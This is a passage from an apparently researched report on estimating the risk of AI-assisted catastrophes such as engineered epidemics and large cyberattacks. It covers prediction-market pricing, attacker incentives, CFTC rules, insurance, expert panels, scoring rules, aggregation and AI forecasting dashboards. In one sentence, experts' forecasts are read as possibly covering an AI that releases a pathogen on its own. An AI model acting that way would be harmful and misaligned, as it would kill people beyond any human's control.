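| 5 years | 0.75% | 18.4 cents | 25 |
| 2 years | 0.30% | 7.8 cents | 26 |
| 1 year | 0.15% | 4.0 cents | 27 |
| 3 months | 0.04% | 1.0 cent | 27 |

The price of a three-month contract is off by at most one percentage point, which may be good enough for a client who only wants to know whether the risk has reached 10%. But its relative error is no smaller than that of a five-year contract, and whole-cent prices would hide any change in the risk below 1%.

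### Being paid after a catastrophe

The calculations so far assume that winners get a dollar and can spend it. After an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, they probably could. Financial markets kept running through COVID-19, which killed millions, and the US stock exchanges reopened within a week of the attacks of 11 September 2001. A large cyberattack is a harder case because it might disable the prediction market or its banks.

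Fox points out that after the worst outcomes, the bettors or the currency may no longer exist. A commenter on the Sentinel post made the same objection to markets on human extinction, and recalled people betting against extinction because they would either win free points or be dead. If there is a 50% chance that the payout never arrives or is worthless, "yes" on a 1.5% risk is worth 0.7 cents to an informed buyer instead of 1.4. "Yes" on extinction is worth nothing. The upper limit on the price doesn't change, because buyers of "no" collect only if the disaster doesn't happen. The price of an extreme catastrophe can therefore be much too low as well as much too high.

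Smaller disasters can push the price of "yes" up, because people who expect to survive but be poor afterwards may pay more for it than its probability justifies, as they do for insurance.

Hanson suggested a market in tickets to a survival shelter. The ticket price should rise as people become more afraid of an apocalypse, and owners could sell while money still had value. But the price reflects only disasters in which a shelter would help, ticket holders would have time to reach it, and, as Fox notes, people would still honour the tickets.

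Fox suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A contract could pay out in a year based on the then-current price of another contract on the epidemic. Traders would be paid before any catastrophe, but they would be forecasting a price with all the distortions described above. If the later price is likely to be 5 cents because of forgone interest, then 5 cents is the right bet today, whatever the danger.

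It would be better to bet on a later panel's estimate. For example, a contract could pay 10 cents for each percentage point in the panel's median estimate next year, up to ten points. If traders expect the panel to say 1.5%, the contract should cost around 15 cents. One year's lost interest can still distort the price by about 4 cents, but that now amounts to 0.4 of a percentage point instead of 4. Traders are predicting the panel's opinion, so any bias the panel members share carries over to the market. The rules must also state how the contract pays out if the epidemic comes before the panel meets.

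### Could the market pay an attacker?

Anyone able to cause the event can buy "yes" shares first. In the subsidised market above, which uses Hanson's automated trader, an attacker could spend about $11,000 on "yes" shares, pushing the price from 1.5 cents to 6, and make a profit of about $330,000 after the attack. The sponsor's money would attract attackers as well as honest forecasters.

One commenter on Fox's essay predicted that somebody would soon do something horrible to win a bet, since gamblers already bribe and injure athletes for modest sums. Another replied that a terrorist could already buy oil futures, blow up a pipeline and profit, yet nobody seemed to finance terrorism that way. The reply is fairly convincing for mass killing, where money is seldom the motive. It is weaker for extortion gangs, which already attack computer systems for profit and could also profit from a contract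 on $1 billion of cyber damage. Contracts that pay out at a low level of financial damage therefore seem more dangerous than contracts on mass death.

Defenders of prediction markets also argue that such trades reveal information. *Mantic Monday* says that insider trading in general hurts other traders but makes the price more accurate. An attacker who drove "yes" to 50 cents would alert people, but one who stopped at 6 cents might not, because a price that low can drift for no reason. This defence is therefore weakest in a market on a rare disaster.

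When it proposed new rules in the Federal Register (2026), the CFTC also warned that people planning an attack on a particular place might buy "no" to make it look safe and divert attention. That seems a minor worry for a two-year contract on a rare event, because the price is already so low that a further fall would reassure no one. The CFTC also argued that the price omits the best evidence, because officials with secret knowledge may not legally trade, and that the chance of profit tempts those officials to leak. A police officer who knew that arrests were imminent might buy "no", and the falling price could warn the plotters.

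Such leaks do happen. Obozrevatel's *Ставки на слова Трампа опинилися під забороною* reports that a former White House employee saw President Trump's speeches in advance and made $107,539 on Kalshi by betting on which words he would use.

The CFTC holds that anyone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of trading. That is plainly right for a specific plot, since a phone call gives them far more information than a trade. The case for markets is stronger for scattered knowledge that few people would think of reporting to the police, such as a virologist's impression that AI models have become good at a difficult laboratory step.

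### The Policy Analysis Market

In the early 2000s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded an attempt to build a market on security threats, called the Policy Analysis Market. A small company, Net Exchange, developed it with Hanson's help. Traders were to bet on political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries, and on combinations of these, such as how unrest in one country would change if the US changed its policy towards another. DARPA hoped to collect knowledge that intelligence agencies' usual reports missed.

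On 28 July 2003, shortly before registration was due to open, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference. They pointed to examples on its website, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible for it, left within weeks.

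Hanson later argued that the examples were incidental to a project about broad regional trends. Nobody ever traded, so the episode is no evidence about whether the prices would have been accurate or whether attackers would have exploited them. It shows that a sponsor can lose a project over a few illustrative questions. A government agency that commissions a market on AI-assisted terrorism should expect the same reaction.

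### What exchanges may list in late 2026

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed the CFTC to prohibit contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it found them contrary to the public interest. According to the Federal Register, Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said it should prevent markets that allow "citizens to profit from devastating events". In 2011 the CFTC banned all five categories without defining them or requiring a public-interest finding in each case, according to the law firm Cahill.

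On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a replacement for the 2011 ban. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the new rule bans none of the categories automatically, but that the CFTC expects to find contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases. The CFTC must begin a review within 10 days of listing and send the exchange its concerns by day 15. The exchange can propose changes or safeguards by day 30, and the CFTC may issue a final order by day 90. If it doesn't, the contract may stay listed. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so the 2011 ban presumably stands until at least February 2027.

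A contract on an AI-assisted terrorist attack would almost certainly fail. A contract on an AI-assisted attack for money would very likely fail too, because the June proposal described contracts on federal crimes as highly likely to fail. The contract on a human-caused epidemic is doubtful, because a terrorist's release of a pathogen could settle it.

The proposal made an exception for general crime rates over extended periods, which might allow a contract on a country's total yearly losses from cybercrime. A contract on epidemic deaths from any cause doesn't obviously involve a prohibited activity either. A client could learn something from both about the total harm, but not how much of it came from AI misuse.

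Congress may impose stricter limits. The Senate passed a bill in November 2026 to ban trading on war and assassination (Jarvis 2026, *Senate Passes Bill To Ban Death-Linked Prediction Markets*). Senator Adam Schiff thinks the CFTC's rule is too favourable to the industry and wants Congress to strike it down, but this would have to survive a presidential veto, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*.

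Polymarket, which long operated offshore, has been freer than Kalshi to offer markets on wars, but it has withdrawn some of them under public pressure. In March 2026 it removed a market on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon that year, after at least $650,000 in trades (The Block, *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash*, 2026). A month later it removed a market on American pilots shot down in Iran and apologised (Rogelberg, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*, 2026). A client could not count on Polymarket keeping a mass-death contract open for two years, even where the law permits it.

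### Play money and points

Manifold's traders mostly stake play money, so they lose no bank interest, but while it is staked they can't use it on questions that settle sooner. This can keep prices too high in the same way. Small markets on Manifold also produce errors that traders might have corrected if real money were at stake, such as the impossible pair of prices on 1,000 and 10,000 deaths.

Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters earn points and can enter 0.3% without tying up money, so lost interest income doesn't distort the result. But the reward for accuracy is small. If the epidemic doesn't happen, someone who said 0.3% gets a logarithmic score only 0.012 better than someone who said 1.5%, and the points have no cash value unless a sponsor adds prizes.

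For a question on catastrophic misuse, a points-based site still looks like the better choice. An attacker could win little or nothing there, and the sponsor doesn't need an exchange willing to defend the contract before the CFTC. The sponsor loses traders who would do serious research for money, but a real-money market on a rare disaster offers them little profit anyway.

### Insurance as a market in extreme risks

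Insurers already price disasters that have never happened. An insurer that charges $3 million a year for a policy paying $100 million must think the yearly chance of a payout is below 3%, or it would expect to lose money. The true probability could be far lower, because the premium also has to cover the cost of the capital behind the policy.

Suppose investors want an extra 3% a year, above the safe rate, for money they might lose. An insurer that holds $100 million to back a single policy of that size, with a 0.3% chance of a payout each year, must charge $3 million for the capital and $0.3 million for expected claims. The premium is 11 times the expected claims, and buyers of "no" face a similar problem. But the insurer can use the same $100 million to back ten unrelated policies, since two payouts in one year are very unlikely. Each customer then pays about $0.6 million, or twice the expected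 claims. An exchange that holds a full dollar for every pair of contracts can't share capital across risks in this way.

The saving depends on the policies being unrelated, but one AI-assisted epidemic or attack on a widely used computer system could produce claims on all ten at once. The insurer would therefore need more capital, and its premiums would be less informative about the probability.

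*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes using insurers' skills without relying on premiums. It argues that analysts cannot list the catastrophes that advanced AI might cause, let alone give each a probability, and that they tend to expect only what has happened before. One team would write detailed scenarios, and underwriters, who price insurance policies, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat. The two groups should work independently, and the scenarios should explain what causes the harm and what might limit it.

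Their simplest model adds up the losses from all events by time *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events occur at a rate of 0.003 a year and cost $100 billion on average, the expected loss is $300 million a year. The formula also shows how much the underwriters must supply, since for an event that has never occurred both the rate and the cost are judgements.

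One existing exercise comes from the US terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine a car bomb in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, that scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The instructions gave the street corner, the wind direction and the area of contamination, and asked each insurer to estimate its losses. Insurers can do this well because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But the programme did not ask them how likely the bomb was, which is harder to estimate, as it is for AI misuse.

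Underwriters have experience pricing rare events, and they lose money if they sell a policy for too little. Carpenter and colleagues don't require anyone to sell insurance against the scenarios, and underwriters who sell none have nothing at stake. Their probabilities are then the opinions of an expert panel.

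## Eliciting and combining the forecasts of experts

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, uses the term "expert elicitation" for formal methods of drawing out experts' judgements and combining them into probabilities. Underwriters, for example, may be asked to put probabilities on scenarios they will never insure. The organiser picks the experts, words the questions, and decides whether panel members may talk to each other and what to pay them for. A formula then combines their answers into one probability. For rare disasters, the choice of formula alone can change that probability by a factor of eight.

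### Whom to recruit

Few people understand every part of an AI-assisted biological attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that a panel needs biosecurity experts to translate a model's test scores into real-world uplift, specialists in biological weapons to judge whether an attack is realistic, and people who work in biodefence to estimate how well each barrier would hold. Biology panels also have almost no sophisticated modern attacks to study, unlike cybersecurity panels, which can draw on decades of breach reports, so their members have to reason about events that have never happened.

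The 2025 biorisk study drew its 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only, and 8 in laboratory biology only. The forecast also depends on terrorists' motives and how fast AI is improving, which these categories don't cover.

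*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the institute invited about 1,500 experts to this study, so only 3% finished it. The invitation told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People who give up a day or two to forecast AI-assisted epidemics are probably more worried about them than people who decline, though nobody has measured the difference. According to the post, a 2026 survey that 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts completed is more trustworthy. That response rate is much better, but the median of 13 forecasts can move a lot if two or three people change their minds. The organiser of a long survey could ask a random sample of those who declined for only their baseline forecast, which takes minutes, and compare their median with that of the participants.

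The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had a more serious problem with its sample of experts. Its organisers recruited them partly through groups that work on existential risk, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Eight of the 14 people classified as biorisk experts were graduate students. The biorisk experts' 3% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens comes from only the seven of them who completed the final survey.

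Experts may not forecast better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the tournament's first 38 settled questions. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict how novices would do in a laboratory trial, the superforecasters came closer than the virologists, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. An organiser should probably recruit both and publish their answers separately.

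Another option is to ask each expert only about what they know. A commenter on the forum post suggested polling virologists on specific matters, such as whether beginners can carry out key laboratory techniques. As an illustration with invented numbers, a terrorism analyst might expect one serious attempt every two years, a virologist might give each attempt a 2% chance of producing a working pathogen, and an epidemiologist might give such a pathogen a 30% chance of killing 100,000 people. The yearly risk is then

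0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Multiplying experts' estimates also multiplies their errors. If three estimates are each twice what they should be, their product is eight times too high. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* guards against this by checking its model against a panel. The model gives estimates from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and the panel of six experts and five superforecasters gave similar medians, with high uncertainty.

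### How to put the question

People who think in percentages rarely give estimates below 1%, and a form that asks for percentages can make this worse. In a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people's estimates of extinction were about six orders of magnitude lower when the form asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when it asked for percentages. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the same effect might explain experts' high estimates. An employee of the institute replied that it probably affected experts and superforecasters less, since experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the institute had not tested it. An organiser could do so by giving each form to half the panel.

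Forecasts also depend on which past cases forecasters count. In 2022, teams estimating the chance that a natural pathogen would kill 1% of humanity within five years most often started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which comes to between 21% and 24% by 2100. There was no such agreement on biological weapons. Most forecasters counted only attacks that would have met the question's criteria, and for most of these questions the count was zero. Others wanted to include failed attempts, or cases where an attacker would have used such a weapon if one had been available. Giving a panel a single list of past attacks partly decides for its members which cases to count, so it is better to provide several lists and ask members which they used.

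A single number also doesn't show how sure each expert is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has each expert give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies inside the range. Thinking about the extremes first is meant to reduce overconfidence.

### Capability conditions in the 2025 biorisk study

The biorisk panel gave baseline forecasts for 2028, then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI models reached some capability by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. In another, AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus, and the median was 1.25%.

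The experts' estimate was slightly lower for the scenario in which half of all non-experts can make influenza than for the one in which a model does well on a written test, although the first sounds far more dangerous. They may have taken the test score as a sign of broader progress, or the difference may be noise. Either way, small differences between the scenarios probably mean little. Safeguards had a large effect, bringing the influenza estimate back down to 0.4%.

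A second problem is that experts seem to change their minds less than they say they will. OpenAI's o3 model had met the condition by April 2025 by matching the top virology team, so the conditional forecasts, taken literally, implied raising the 2028 estimate to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues began work on their survey that August, asked nearly the same question, and got a median of 0.3%. However, the panels had different members, and some respondents may not have known about o3's score. Answering thirteen questions in a row about how AI might raise a risk could encourage experts to overstate how much they would change their minds.

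The charts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* show a 95% interval around each median. The interval estimates how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, so it can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of the experts' answers. Parry and colleagues published the spread of answers to their own question. A quarter of their 77 forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. Among the 15 who had best predicted the laboratory trial, the median was 0.18%, and the middle half still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

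### Slow and rapid progress in the LEAP survey

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

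In 2022 the superforecasters were much less worried than the experts. Here they were slightly more worried, which suggests that the two groups disagree more about how bad the harm from AI could get than about whether AI will cause serious harm.

The panel also forecast the timing. If such an event happens, both groups gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. (This is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products.)

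LEAP asked experts to forecast an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
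| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The experts' unconditional forecasts were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If progress could only be slow or rapid, both figures would imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. Comparing the two kinds of forecast is a useful check on consistency, because an unconditional forecast should lie within the range of the conditional ones.

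The 10% covers accidents and AI acting on its own as well as misuse. It also depends on what forecasters count as related to AI. In a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. By that reasoning, a nuclear war might count as an AI catastrophe just because generals used AI to plan it.

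LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime avoid this problem because the definition doesn't mention AI. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The difference, $24 billion a year, is a rough estimate of what rapid rather than slow AI progress would add to one kind of deliberate harm. Fraud accounts for much of that harm, though, and few of the crimes would be catastrophic.

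### Whether to let the panel confer

The 2022 tournament tested whether experts' forecasts converge when they argue with each other. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and explained their reasons in writing. The organisers then put them in teams to compare forecasts, and each team wrote the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. Participants could earn money for persuading others.

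Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people looked for confirming evidence because nobody would ever prove them wrong about the distant future. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

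The format may be partly to blame. Commenting on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The organisers kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the discussions, because written arguments about how a pathogen could kill billions might help someone cause such a catastrophe. Participants answered these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and gave no reasons for their forecasts. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the medians below.

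| Question | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Expected biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Expected biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

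The first row comes from the main tournament and the next two from the closing survey. Dividing the extinction row by the row above it gives the share of such catastrophes that would end in extinction. The experts' medians imply one in three, and the superforecasters' imply one in eighty. The two groups are within a factor of four on the chance that an engineered pathogen kills 1% or 10% of humanity, so their hundredfold disagreement about extinction is mostly about whether anyone would survive. Because of the secrecy, no written argument explains this disagreement.

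The experts' zero in the last row is also hard to reconcile with their 10.25% in the first, because 1% of humanity is 80 million people. The experts may have been thinking of laboratory accidents, attacks after 2050 or, as the institute suggests, an AI that releases a pathogen on its own. Or they may not have connected the two questions. Software that showed each member their own related answers side by side would catch such contradictions without revealing anything to the rest of the panel.

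Parry and colleagues had more success in bringing forecasters' estimates closer together. Three months after their first survey, they showed 65 of the forecasters other members' forecasts and the result of the laboratory trial, in which access to AI models had given novices no significant help. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the interquartile range narrowed notably on several questions. Forecasters may find a measured result more persuasive than an argument. But they saw the trial result and each other's forecasts together, so some of the narrowing could be imitation.

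One common compromise is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts make private estimates, discuss their differences, and then revise their estimates in private. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it to estimate uplift. Keeping both rounds of estimates lets the organiser see how much the discussion changed them and in which direction.

Another approach is to have people who disagree look together for evidence that would settle their dispute. Hadshar describes a project with 22 people in two groups, one that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

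### Paying for honesty when no outcome will arrive in time

Questions about 2100 won't resolve in time to pay today's forecasters by a proper scoring rule. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each member according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and answer truthfully can best predict its median by working out the true answer.

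Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers encourages careful work only if they expect others to work carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. All three could say zero without any thought, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they have all settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, only 500 million is stable. The argument also assumes that everyone who does the modelling expects the others who do it to reach the same answer.

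Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who made ten forecasts. Some were paid by reciprocal scoring, some by an ordinary proper scoring rule, and a control group was not rewarded for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that people under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper rule. It also notes that the experiment was closer to a related method, which scores people against a stand-in for the truth, than to reciprocal scoring.

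These were everyday questions about things like vaccinations, commodity prices and the weather, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*. Informed people tend to agree on such questions, so predicting others' forecasts is much like predicting the outcome. Catastrophic misuse is different because everyone on the panel knows that informed people disagree. Suppose a virologist believes the risk is 3% but expects the other group's median to be 0.3%. Under reciprocal scoring, she scores better by writing 0.3%. If most of the panel privately agrees with her but each member expects the others to repeat the published figure, the survey result will match that figure and nobody will learn that most of the panel thinks the risk is higher.

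*Reciprocal Scoring* argues that people with strong forecasting records have no reason to expect bias from one another, but nobody has a track record on catastrophic misuse.

Private knowledge raises a similar difficulty, because a forecaster has no incentive to use information the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. A panel the size of the biorisk study's could be split into two groups of only 23, and each group would have about a 9% chance of missing the fact. Even if someone discovers it, the group's median won't move unless that person convinces many of the others, and a biologist with sensitive knowledge of pathogens may not be free to share it.

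The paper's second study asked superforecasters to predict each other's estimates of how 13 government policies affected US deaths from COVID-19. The groups largely agreed. Astral Codex Ten compared their ranking with a leading scientific paper and found it reasonable, but pointed out that forecasters could have reached the same ranking by finding that paper. So agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that they are right.

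The question wording in that study is worth copying even without reciprocal scoring. Governments tend to order masks when an epidemic is already bad, so a forecaster told to assume a mask order may predict more deaths despite believing that masks save lives. Karger and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. A biorisk panel could likewise ask what would happen if a more capable model were released tomorrow and everything else stayed the same. This would separate the effect of the model from that of the general progress its existence implies.

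The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring as one incentive among several. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that participants could also earn money for persuasive arguments and for forecasting smaller events along the way, such as a limited nuclear exchange. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Better judges may be less worried, or people near the middle of a group may just find it easier to guess what the group thinks, since superforecasters, the less worried side, made up more than half of the participants.

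Ordinary scoring can go wrong too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a Brier score weighted by participation, used on some forecasting sites, isn't proper. Take a question that runs for 100 days, and someone who forecasts only during the first ten. If the event happens on day ten and closes the question, the site counts that person as having taken part throughout. If it never happens, they took part for only a tenth of the time, so a mistake costs a tenth as much. Someone who believes that there is a 0.3% chance of the event by day ten, and none afterwards, does best by stating

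0.003 / (0.003 + 0.1 × 0.997) = 2.9%,

which is almost ten times their real belief. A question on an epidemic or an attack has exactly this form, because "yes" settles it early and "no" settles it only at the deadline.

A sensible design would pay panel members for their time and use a proper scoring rule on related questions that will be settled within a year or two. For the catastrophe itself, it would ask each member for their own forecast and their prediction of the panel's median, and reward only the prediction of the median. The gap between the two would show whether members are holding back views they think are unpopular.

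### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The forecasters are invented, but 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile in the survey by Parry and colleagues. The median of the five forecasts is 0.3%, and the mean is about 2.3%.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives 0.00279, which converts back to a probability of 0.28%. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) combines its members' estimates with a geometric mean. For example, its three forecasters put the risk of accidental harm from biology or chemistry at 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and it published 2.6%. The median would have been 2% and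 the mean 4.3%.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each method responds to.

| The five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As given | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.28% |
| 10% becomes 30% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.36% |
| 0.005% becomes 0.00005% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.3% becomes 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.35% |

The mean of a panel's forecasts depends almost entirely on the most worried person, and the median on whoever is in the middle. The geometric mean responds to extremes in both directions, including differences between tiny numbers that most people can't judge. It also becomes zero if anyone answers zero, which does happen. In 2022, the median biorisk expert expected no biological attacks on the largest scale.

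### Which figure suits which decision

For a decision about spending, the mean is the most defensible way to combine the forecasts. Suppose a government can halve the risk of the 2028 epidemic for $5 billion, and the epidemic would cost $1 trillion. If the government has no reason to trust one forecaster over another, it should give each a one in five chance of being right, which makes its own probability the mean of the five forecasts. Halving a 2.3% risk saves $11.4 billion on average, so the programme is worth its cost. With the median, the average saving is only $1.5 billion, and the government would reject the programme.

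But 88% of that mean comes from the person who said 10%. Before spending $5 billion, the government should find out why. The person may have known something about a terrorist group, misread the question, or typed 10% to mean "unlikely".

The median better describes what a typical panel member thinks, and it is better for tracking a panel over time because one newcomer with an extreme view can't move it far. On the 2022 tournament's 38 settled questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. Those questions can't show whether the median or the mean is better for catastrophes, since a panel that gives 0.3% and one that gives 2.3% will both look accurate in nearly every year.

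The geometric mean of odds suits a panel whose forecast an organiser wants to update as news arrives. If a new finding multiplies every member's odds by five, it also multiplies the combined odds by five, so the organiser gets the same result by updating each forecast or only the combined one. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order matters. In the example, updating the five forecasts and then averaging them gives 8.5%, while averaging first and then updating gives 10.5%.

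Some decisions depend on a threshold, such as a rule that a ministry will stockpile vaccines if the yearly risk reaches 1%. The five forecasts trigger that rule under the mean but not under the other two methods, so the ministry has to choose its method before it sees the forecasts. It could also ask what share of forecasters put the risk at 1% or higher, which would preserve some of the disagreement. That share is two out of five here and was at least a quarter in the survey by Parry and colleagues.

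Comparing two medians can mislead a client. Suppose three experts give baseline forecasts of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. When asked to assume some condition about AI, the first raises 0.1% to 1.5% and the others don't change their forecasts. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, as it did in the biorisk study, although two of the three experts think the condition makes no difference. To find the typical change, the organiser has to take the median of the experts' individual changes, which here is zero. LEAP did this for AI's share of catastrophic risk, calculating each respondent's ratio before taking the median.

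Readers cannot do any of these calculations from a headline figure, so a client should require the organiser to publish every answer without names, linked so that readers can follow one person's answers across questions. With a panel as small as seven biorisk experts, linked answers might identify someone, so the organiser should get members' consent before the survey begins.

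## Using AI models as forecasters

AI models can answer a thousand linked questions every week, which no organiser could get 46 biologists to do. By late 2026 they forecast ordinary events well enough for the Forecasting Research Institute to publish the models' estimates of catastrophic risk and compare them with those of its human panel. As recently as October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that superforecasters still forecast better than the leading large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

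### From a question to a probability

The simplest AI forecasters are little more than a news search and a prompt. Metaculus ran 65 of them in early 2026, with different models but the same prompt of about 30 lines. Each bot collects news about the question and passes it to the model with the resolution criteria. The prompt tells the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario in which the event doesn't happen and one in which it does. It also reminds the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. The model ends its answer with a probability as a percentage. The bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the answers.

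Commercial systems do more research. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards old or irrelevant pages and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final number. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times.

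### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model chooses its own searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median.

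The table compares the medians from 10 September with those of the experts on LEAP, the institute's standing human panel, who answered similar questions in May and June. The event being forecast is a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Cause and forecaster | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, according to AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
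| AI, according to LEAP experts | not given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause, according to AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause, according to LEAP experts | not given | not given | 4.2% | 10% |

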